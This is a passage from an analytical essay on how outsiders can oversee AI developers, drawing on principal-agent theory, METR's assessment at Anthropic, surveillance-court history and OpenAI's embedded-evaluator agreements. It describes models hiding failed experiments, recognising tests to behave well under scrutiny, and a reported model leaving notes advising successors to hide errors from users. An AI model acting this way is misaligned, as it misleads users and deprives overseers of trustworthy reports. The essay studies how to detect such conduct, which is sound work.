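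Two of the six premises correspond to terms in this condition. Whether outsiders can learn enough determines p, and whether they can compel obedience determines q and s. Acting in time has no term, because the condition assumes that a punishment next year deters today. That assumption is reasonable for a general who will still be subject to the president next year, but it fails for an act that makes the agent too strong to punish, since what matters is the value of q after the act.

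An AI developer also differs from an army in ways that mostly weaken the overseer's position:

- Civilians tell an army what to do. A developer chooses its own goals, and a regulator only sets limits on them. Unless a law says exactly what the developer owes the public, nobody can show that it has shirked.
- A legislature pays for the army and a president can dismiss its generals. A developer earns its own revenue and its own board appoints its chief executive, so an overseer may find both q and s smaller.
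- The gain from disobedience may be far larger. A general who wins a quarrel over policy gets a larger budget or a mission he prefers. A developer that secretly builds a much better model might gain a permanent advantage, and an ordinary fine would look small beside that.
- American officers have a long tradition of obeying civilians, which gives h a substantial value. No such tradition binds a developer to its overseer.

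Feaver doubted that his model was useful where armies had no settled habit of obeying civilians and coups were a real danger. But the essay on Africa argues that the model still helps to analyse such countries, and that regional organisations can strengthen civilians whose own armies do not respect them. For a dominant developer, the corresponding help would have to come from other governments. Feaver also designed the model for everyday control over policy and set aside how to prevent a coup, so it offers little guidance about a developer trying to escape its overseer.

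An AI company is in some ways easier to oversee than an army. It has no soldiers, and it works under laws the state already enforces against other companies. AI systems may also be easier to monitor than troops in the field, because software can record each step they take. Those records would help an overseer only if it could see them and trust that they were complete.

### Why a leader might want to be removable

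In Feaver's model, the principal restrains an agent that would rather be free. The economist Roger Myerson showed in "The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State" (2008) that a leader can have his own reasons to accept restraint.

In Myerson's game-theoretic model, leaders compete to rule, and each needs supporters to fight for him. Supporters take a risk now for a reward promised later, which the leader is tempted to withhold once he has won. Potential supporters foresee this, so a leader whom nobody can judge attracts only limited support, even if he intends to be generous. He does better by organising his supporters into something like a court, where they learn how he treats each of them and can together bring him down if he cheats.

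An invented example shows why the court matters. A leader owes each of 20 supporters a reward of 5, and he loses 2 for each supporter who leaves. If only the cheated supporter leaves, the leader saves 5 and loses 2, so he cheats. If all 20 leave whenever he cheats one of them, he saves 5 and loses 40, so he gives the reward. People can see that he will keep his word and are willing to join him, so the power to remove him makes him stronger.

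Myerson's argument supports the general case for accountability, since it gives a chief executive a selfish reason to accept a check. An AI company's staff may accept lower pay or longer hours because its leaders promise to put safety first, and that promise is worth more if the staff can act together when the leaders break it. But the argument favours internal checks over external ones. The people who can remove Myerson's leader are his own supporters, who hear about broken promises from one another and can punish him by withdrawing the help he needs, without an investigation or a court order. A regulator has to discover the breach and then find a way to punish it.

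An outsider the leader depended on could serve the same function. A large investor might qualify, or a government that supplies the developer with land and electricity. An inspector whose only power is to write a report would not qualify, unless investors or customers left because of the report.

Myerson's argument has two limits when applied to a dominant developer. First, his court protects a leader's promises to supporters, who may be content with a leader who pays them well and harms outsiders. Second, the leader needs supporters only because rivals may challenge him. A developer without serious rivals, whose AI systems do most of the research, would need fewer people and could break promises to them with less risk. Its leader would then have the least reason to accept a check when the check mattered most, which is a reason to set it up before the developer becomes dominant.

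### Amodei's proposal

The most prominent recent proposal to place outsiders inside AI companies came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that, judging by the attack on Hugging Face, a more capable group of agents might do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

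He proposed three steps. Every leading AI company would admit embedded evaluators from independent organisations such as METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies.

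The evaluators would verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help judge both finished models and the training process. The Indian Express reported that they would have desks, badges, company laptops, and access mostly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, added that they would have the right to publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control, though the labs and evaluators were soon negotiating the extent of that right. Explaining why he wanted the evaluators, Amodei conceded that although Anthropic already published risk reports hundreds of pages long, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

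Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that supervisors are in banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Without that government power, he thought, the arrangement would look more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose accounts it audited before the energy company collapsed in scandal. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expected that people with the same skills earning a fifth as much would end up applying for them.

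In Feaver's terms, evaluators make detection more likely but, apart from bad publicity, do little to make punishment more likely or more severe. Karpf's objection is strong against a purely voluntary scheme but weaker against Amodei's proposal, which also called on governments to require evaluators at other leading companies. Anthropic had already argued, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for requiring developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Amodei defended starting voluntarily by arguing that laws take time and AI is moving quickly. How useful the evaluators are before a law exists remains in dispute, as does whether companies that helped design the scheme will shape the law to suit themselves. The New Indian Express, in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, recalled the economist George Stigler's argument that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs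 them.

Amodei's essay supports the six premises only in part, because he did not propose a dominant developer under a single command. He addressed every frontier company, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he wrote of a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. He wanted democracies to stay ahead of China, which is different from wanting one company to stay ahead of all the others. He also proposed that evaluators work alongside a company's own safety staff rather than replace them, as part of a wider effort to strengthen safety inside the company.

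In his description, the evaluators would verify and report but have no power to stop a training run. He also distinguished pacing from halting, so the scheme does not depend on anyone being able to shut a developer down. The November essay proposed legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and the pace of development generally. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mowshowitz agreed, but warned that the tests and audits might have no force, and wanted Anthropic to lead in explaining how to give them some.

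Amodei's essays mainly support premise 3, that outsiders can learn enough. They also give some support to the idea that overseers can act in time, because slower development would leave them longer to react. The essays leave it to governments to compel compliance.

In the November essay, Amodei also made a promise of the kind Myerson analysed. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained why he expected to notice in time, or why he would then stop. An evaluator with full access and freedom to publish could help Anthropic notice. Making the company stop would take someone whose refusal it could not ignore, such as a government with legal powers or enough of its own staff acting together.

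## Whether outsiders can learn enough

The third premise is that outsiders can learn enough about a developer's conduct to judge it. The developer might withhold important records, or outsiders might see the records but be unable to interpret them. They might also reach the right conclusion but be unable to show anyone else why they believe it.

### Access, evidence and publicity

Access is what an overseer is allowed to examine, evidence is what it can establish by examining it, and publicity is what everyone else can check. Access does not guarantee evidence, as *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) pointed out after several AI companies had promised to admit outside evaluators.

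Suppose an inspector has access to every file at the hypothetical developer whose new model is to build its own successor. The files include millions of records of experiments, most of them written by the model. If the model has been hiding its failed experiments, the records will look fine, and she may establish nothing. Even if she does find proof, it might consist of details of the training method that the company refuses to let rivals see. The public would then have to take her word for it.

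Strictly, premise 3 requires only access and evidence, because an overseer that knows the truth and can act on it does not need the public to know it too. But many overseers can do little except inform people, so how much they can achieve depends largely on what they are allowed to publish. Publicity is also the main way anyone can find out whether an overseer is doing its job.

### Authority without information

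A law can give an overseer the right to decide without giving it the knowledge to decide well. In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. They argued that real authority usually lies with whoever has the information.

In their model, a principal with formal authority and an agent who works for the principal must choose one of several projects or do nothing. The projects look alike until somebody investigates them, and some are so bad that nobody would choose at random. The principal's investigation succeeds with probability E and reveals everything about the projects. Otherwise it reveals nothing. The agent's investigation succeeds with probability e.

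An informed principal picks the project that suits the principal best, which is worth B. An uninformed principal has to listen to the agent. If the agent is informed, it proposes its own favourite, which is worth only α × B to the principal, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests agree. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing and gain nothing. The principal can therefore expect

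E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of investigating.

Suppose an overseer must approve everything a developer does. The overseer learns enough to judge for itself in 20% of cases (E = 0.2), while the developer knows what it is doing in 90% (e = 0.9). If B = 100 and α = 0.6, and we ignore the cost of investigating, the overseer's expected payoff is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 63.2. It makes the real decision in 20% of cases and follows the developer in 72%, and nothing happens in the remaining 8%. Because its signature is on every approval, anyone reading the files would think it was in charge throughout. If E rose to 0.6, the overseer would make three times as many real decisions without any change in the law.

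The uninformed overseer approves the developer's proposals because the model assumes that they are better for it than doing nothing. That assumption is reasonable for a company's head office and one of its divisions, but it may be false for an AI developer. Suppose that 19 out of 20 proposals are worth 60 to the public and the other does damage of 2,000. Approving a proposal blindly is then worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −43 on average, so an overseer that cannot tell them apart should refuse all of them, including the 19 good ones. An overseer with a veto but no information can only approve everything or refuse everything, and a government that wants the benefits of AI will press it to approve.

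Aghion and Tirole also found that close supervision reduces an agent's effort, because the agent gains less from investigating projects if an informed principal is likely to overrule it. They concluded that a principal may do better by staying partly ignorant, for example by supervising too many people to interfere with each one. This is probably a minor problem here, because a developer has strong commercial reasons to understand its own models whether or not an overseer is watching.

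A more serious difference is that the principal in the model always knows whether its investigation has succeeded. A real overseer usually has only some of the relevant information, often chosen by the developer. It may think it is informed when it isn't, and then it will approve the developer's preferred option while believing it has decided independently.

### A ladder of access

An overseer can raise E by getting closer to the developer's work. At the lowest level of access, it tests a finished model, often through the same interface that customers use. It can prove that a model is capable of something dangerous by getting the model to do it. Proving that a model can't do something is much harder, since a better tester might succeed where the last one failed.

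Outsiders who test released models also learn nothing about the models that a company keeps to itself, and in 2026 that was a large gap. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR later estimated 1.9, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says was higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, lists three of them, which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

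Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. He also reported that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Both underestimated the speed-up, though they were among the outsiders best placed to judge it.

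Developers can also let outsiders test unreleased models. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies shared the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited text a model writes while working through a problem, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

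With more access, an overseer can read the developer's internal documents. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR read drafts with and without the redactions, then asked for more evidence, which it received in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

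Outsiders can find serious faults in a developer's risk report just by reading it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do the research unaided. By the autumn, METR had concluded that this was happening at Anthropic.

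An overseer who only reads documents learns only what somebody wrote down and chose to hand over. The overseer can see where a document has been redacted, but not what was left out of it. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any particular redactions in the February report. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. A document review also depends on the developer's good faith, since a developer that wanted to mislead its reviewers could write a consistent set of misleading documents.

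Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during its months of training. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, has argued against relying on tests of the final checkpoint. By the end of training, a model may have learned to recognise a test and behave well during it. An overseer with access to earlier checkpoints can compare them with the final one. Suppose one checkpoint conceals failed experiments in 10% of tests and a later one in none, but the later one remarks far more often in its chain of thought that someone is probably testing it. The overseer would have reason to suspect that the model had become better at hiding its behaviour, which the later checkpoint's perfect score alone would not reveal.

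Testing during training also shows roughly when a fault appeared, and so what might have caused it, while the developer can still easily change course. But even with every checkpoint, an overseer can't learn what the company plans to do with the model. In the hypothetical case, the danger came from the chief executive's plan to let the model build its successor, which nobody could discover by testing the model.

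At the highest level of access, the overseer works inside the company. It can ask an engineer why a number changed, request an analysis that nobody had thought to do, and hear about plans before anyone writes them down. It will still miss whatever staff are forbidden to discuss or don't think to mention.

Greater access doesn't settle how far an overseer should believe what it finds. "Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, addresses this problem by proposing four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception by the company. An evaluator working in the company's offices can still offer little assurance if all its figures come from spreadsheets that the company prepared. To offer more, it has to compare the company's statements with evidence that the company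 could not easily have forged, such as an electricity bill, a supplier's invoices or a log that nobody can edit afterwards.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest published test of what an outsider can learn near the top of the ladder. METR asked whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. These questions bear directly on whether a company is close to having its models build their own successors.

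According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what the team saw. It included:

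- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the computing power that Anthropic used for training in many areas
- records of improvements in training methods
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents, and the amount of code that staff produced
- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them
- internal documents on research that AI had done by itself

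METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive. Two of the company's leading experts on measuring the speed-up met frequently with METR's team, collected data for it and commented on its analysis.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year before that date, for example, a speed-up of 1.9 times would mean that they rose by 19 points a year afterward.

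| What was estimated | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement about Anthropic | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. The bottom of the range, 1.1, is close to no speed-up, so the result depends a good deal on how it is calculated. The index also covers well-specified tasks that are easy to mark, and METR was unsure how far progress on them carried over to other work. METR also warned that the benchmarks were becoming too easy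 to show differences between strong models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, though it called this very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, AI added about 80% of the old pace and other factors added the rest. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told the evaluators that AI mostly helped people do research and could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

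METR had to decide how much to believe its sources. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. An outsider with only a day to investigate might have accepted that figure. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR's own estimate was about a sixth as large. The example supports having overseers with enough skill and time to question what people tell them.

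METR was less sure about the future. It saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident because its understanding of such obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This is probably the most useful admission in the assessment for anyone designing an overseer, because if experts with extraordinary access kept changing their minds over eleven weeks, a shorter visit might well have produced a firm conclusion that was wrong.

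Anthropic also controlled the scope of the inquiry. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny does not report a reason, and there may have been a good one. But a regulator would want to know that division, because a company can easily say it cares about safety, and the division shows how much computing power it is willing to use for that purpose.

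### What the public could check

Anthropic had a *redaction right*, a developer's right to remove specified information from an overseer's published findings. It could remove anything that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR freely shared its broad conclusions about risk, but reported that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR's full report was about 100 pages long.

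METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of improvements in training methods, and details of obstacles and forecasts. So the estimate of 1.9, which several news stories reported, was part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed the public to see. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

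On the same day, METR released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the report Anthropic had published in August. METR had read both the public report and a private version. It agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

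Markus Brinsa, a business consultant, compared the public and private versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In public, Anthropic acknowledged a marked speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

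The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and nobody has shown that the company meant to deceive. But a reader of that sentence would have thought the matter settled, though the people who wrote it did not. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the speed-up. Testing released models would not have revealed this. Revealing it required someone who could read the private version and was free to say that it differed from the public one.

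Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off, though Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons. He added that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his.

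His argument about a roadmap is good while several companies are racing, and anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly has reason to take it seriously. It justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a government department or a committee of legislators that could see it in confidence. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Safety and profit also favoured the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which of them decided any particular case. Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public, so it had more reason to guard its methods just when everyone else had more reason to ask about them.

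A dominant developer could not use the roadmap argument so easily, since it has no close rivals. It could still say that thieves or a hostile government might use the information.

McCandlish distinguished METR's assessment from the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic and METR had begun planning the assessment earlier in the year. In October 2026, Anthropic set out three tiers of access for the embedded evaluators. Because access varies by tier, the word "embedded" is less informative by itself, and evaluators could help readers by stating which tier each finding depends on.

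### A court that relied on the government

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a much older example of similar oversight, and it has legal powers that METR lacked. Congress created it in 1978 to decide whether the American government may spy on particular people, and it later began deciding whether the government may run whole surveillance programmes. Its judges read secret material and can refuse permission, but they usually hear only from the government.

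From 2006 the court allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. Analysts were allowed to search the records only with telephone numbers that they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had also been comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of numbers, most of which had never met that standard. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had. The court had repeatedly renewed its permission based on sworn descriptions that were wrong.

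Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that the government had broken the rules protecting Americans so often that this part of the scheme had "never functioned effectively". For some months afterwards, he made the NSA ask for the court's approval before searching the records. The NSA's explanation was that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system. An AI developer could easily be in the same position, particularly if its models had written much of the system, and might then give an overseer false answers in good faith.

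The court was similarly surprised in 2011, when the government disclosed that an NSA programme collecting internet traffic was gathering bundles of messages, some of which had nothing to do with the agency's targets. Judge John Bates complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had revealed a "substantial misrepresentation regarding the scope of a major collection program". In response to the court's concerns, NSA analysts read a random sample of about 50,000 of the more than 13 million items that this part of the programme had collected in six months. From this sample, Bates concluded that the NSA was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. He found that its procedures broke the law and the Constitution, and the government changed them within weeks.

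This episode is more encouraging than it first looks. A judge with no technical staff obtained good evidence by insisting on numbers and getting a random sample, which left the NSA little room to choose flattering examples. Someone overseeing an AI developer could likewise ask for a random sample of a model's working records. But NSA employees read and classified the sample, and the court would not have known to ask for it if the government had kept quiet.

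In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about these programmes, Walton told the Washington Post that the court had to rely on the accuracy of the information the government gave it. He said that it "does not have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance", and that other courts were in the same position. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges had all the formal authority they needed, but the NSA had much of the real authority because it supplied the information.

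METR's position at Anthropic was nearly the reverse. Its researchers could analyse data themselves and knew when to discount a survey, but they couldn't compel anyone to give them anything. An overseer with the court's powers and METR's skills would do better than either, though it would still need a source of information that the developer did not control. Congress took a small step in this direction in 2015, when it told the surveillance court to call on outside experts in cases that raised new or significant legal questions, unless the court thought it inappropriate. These experts can challenge the government's arguments, but they can't search its computers for facts.

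### Trusting an overseer with secret evidence

When an overseer cannot publish its evidence, the public has to decide whether to believe the overseer. In "Secrecy Surrogates" (2020), the law professor Ashley Deeks used the word "surrogates" for those who can see a government's secrets and check them on everyone else's behalf. She thought traditional surrogates, such as congressional committees and courts, provided only limited checks on the American executive. She drew attention to technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies, which scholars had neglected as surrogates.

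The newer surrogates that Deeks describes learn secrets because the government needs their help, and they have their own interests to protect. Yahoo, for example, resisted surveillance orders in 2007 because it had to carry them out against its own users. It fought the government in the surveillance court and lost, but the judges heard an argument that the government would not have made.

An AI developer's suppliers also see part of what it does. A cloud company knows how much computing power the developer rents, and a chip maker knows how many chips it has bought. Neither knows what the developer is training, but an evaluator could compare their figures with the developer's own account. The figures could corroborate findings such as METR's conclusion about training compute. Suppliers are weak substitutes for internal checks in other respects, since they want to keep a very large customer.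 A dominant developer might also own its data centres and design its own chips, and would then have fewer suppliers who could reveal what it is doing.

Readers can still learn something from an overseer whose evidence they can't see. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious fault. An honest overseer reports a fault in 80% of cases where there is one and in 10% of cases where there is none. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that the developer has captured the overseer, which would then always report that all is well.

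| What the overseer reports | Chance of a fault if the overseer is certainly honest | Chance of a fault if it may be captured |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 5% | 11% |
| A fault | 67% | 67% |

The possibility that the developer has captured the overseer doubles the risk that remains after a reassuring report. It doesn't change the risk after an alarming report, because a captured overseer would never have issued one. Secret evidence therefore deserves more weight when the overseer's conclusion is unwelcome to the developer.

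By this standard, METR's finding that Anthropic's public report understated the speed-up is easier to accept on trust than its finding that the July models posed little risk. But Anthropic had reasons to welcome the first finding too, since news of rapid progress may please investors and supports Amodei's argument that the industry should slow down.

METR gave readers some help in judging its independence. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Disclosures like these let readers adjust their trust, but they don't remove the pressure on the evaluator.

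A second evaluator, chosen separately and shown the same evidence, would help more. If the two disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was open to dispute without seeing it. Delayed publication is another possibility. The government released the surveillance court's opinions of 2009 and 2011 only in 2013, but since then anyone has been able to compare what the judges knew with what they decided. An AI developer could agree to release the evidence behind an assessment after a fixed period, once its rivals had caught up with the methods. A dominant developer would be harder to persuade, because its rivals might not catch up for many years, if at all.

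## How far outside checks depend on people inside

The six premises rest on an unstated assumption that outside checks would still work if nobody inside the developer were willing to disagree with its leaders and tell outsiders why. Metzger's view that internal and external checks reinforce each other suggests that this assumption is wrong. The cases of Boeing and OpenAI provide evidence about companies.

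### Patrols and alarms

In "Congressional Oversight Overlooked" (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways a legislature can watch government agencies. In *police-patrol* oversight, legislators look for problems in a sample of an agency's work by reading documents, commissioning studies or questioning officials. In *fire-alarm* oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, complain about them, and seek a remedy from the courts or Congress. Legislators then respond to the complaints.

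McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly preferred alarms to patrols, in answer to scholars who had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it patrolled so little. Patrols cover only a sample, and much of the time goes to conduct that bothers nobody, whereas the people who raise an alarm do most of the work of finding the problem. McCubbins and Schwartz also thought alarms would often catch more violations, because laws tend to state their aims vaguely and it may take a complaint to show that an agency has violated them.

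Outside checks can work without insiders when the people who are harmed know about it. A farmer who is wrongly refused a subsidy will notice. But when an unreleased AI model hides its failed experiments, nobody outside the company is affected, so only employees can report it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argued that whistleblowers are probably the only way for the public to find out whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards.

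An invented example shows how easily this kind of warning can fail. Ten engineers have each seen evidence that a model hides failures, and each decides independently whether to tell an outside evaluator. The table gives the chance that at least one of them does.

| Whom the evaluator can hear from | Each engineer speaks with probability 20% | Each engineer speaks with probability 5% |
|---|---|---|
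| All ten engineers | 89% | 40% |
| Only two of them | 36% | 10% |

Frightening the engineers or limiting the evaluator's contacts cuts the chance by more than half, and doing both nearly eliminates it. With a frightened staff, the real chance could be even lower, because fear tends to affect everyone at once, so the engineers' decisions would not be independent.

Outsiders could try to check everything themselves instead of relying on people inside. An AI company's computers record a great deal, and AI systems can read far more of it than people can. Three researchers from METR and another nonprofit tried this when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total, and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose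 judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

AI reviewers will probably improve, which would make patrols more effective. But records of what models did contain little evidence of what executives intend, and someone still has to explain the records. More access alone doesn't solve the problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expected METR's small team at Anthropic to spend most of its time keeping up with what employees can read.

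### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI said that outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that the company had not named a partner or set terms of access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

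| Organisation | Its task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

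Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

Apollo's task comes closest to the hypothetical case of a model that builds its own successor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. OpenAI had already seen similar behavior. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports the company's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users.

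Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. Outsiders or monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo can investigate the effects of training largely from data and checkpoints. Establishing that models never attempted subversion during internal use will be harder. An engineer might have noticed an attempt that OpenAI's monitors missed, and the agreement restricts Apollo's access to engineers more than its access to anything else.

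OpenAI chooses which employees may discuss confidential matters with Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack and that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to speak to employees at all. She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

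Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable, since an engineer may be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct a rumour. The engineer's tip is also still useful, because Apollo can look for the evidence itself. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, it tells OpenAI what someone has said, and if the list of approved contacts is short, the company may be able to guess who it was. An engineer who foresees this may not speak to Apollo at all.

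OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list, and that it had a process for providing statements about things assessors learned informally. Apollo's agreement also gives it some protection. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and may redact confidential evidence, but it may not do either simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also tell the public about the limits on its work.

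Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but he thought it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI instead linked it to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as calling this only a first phase.

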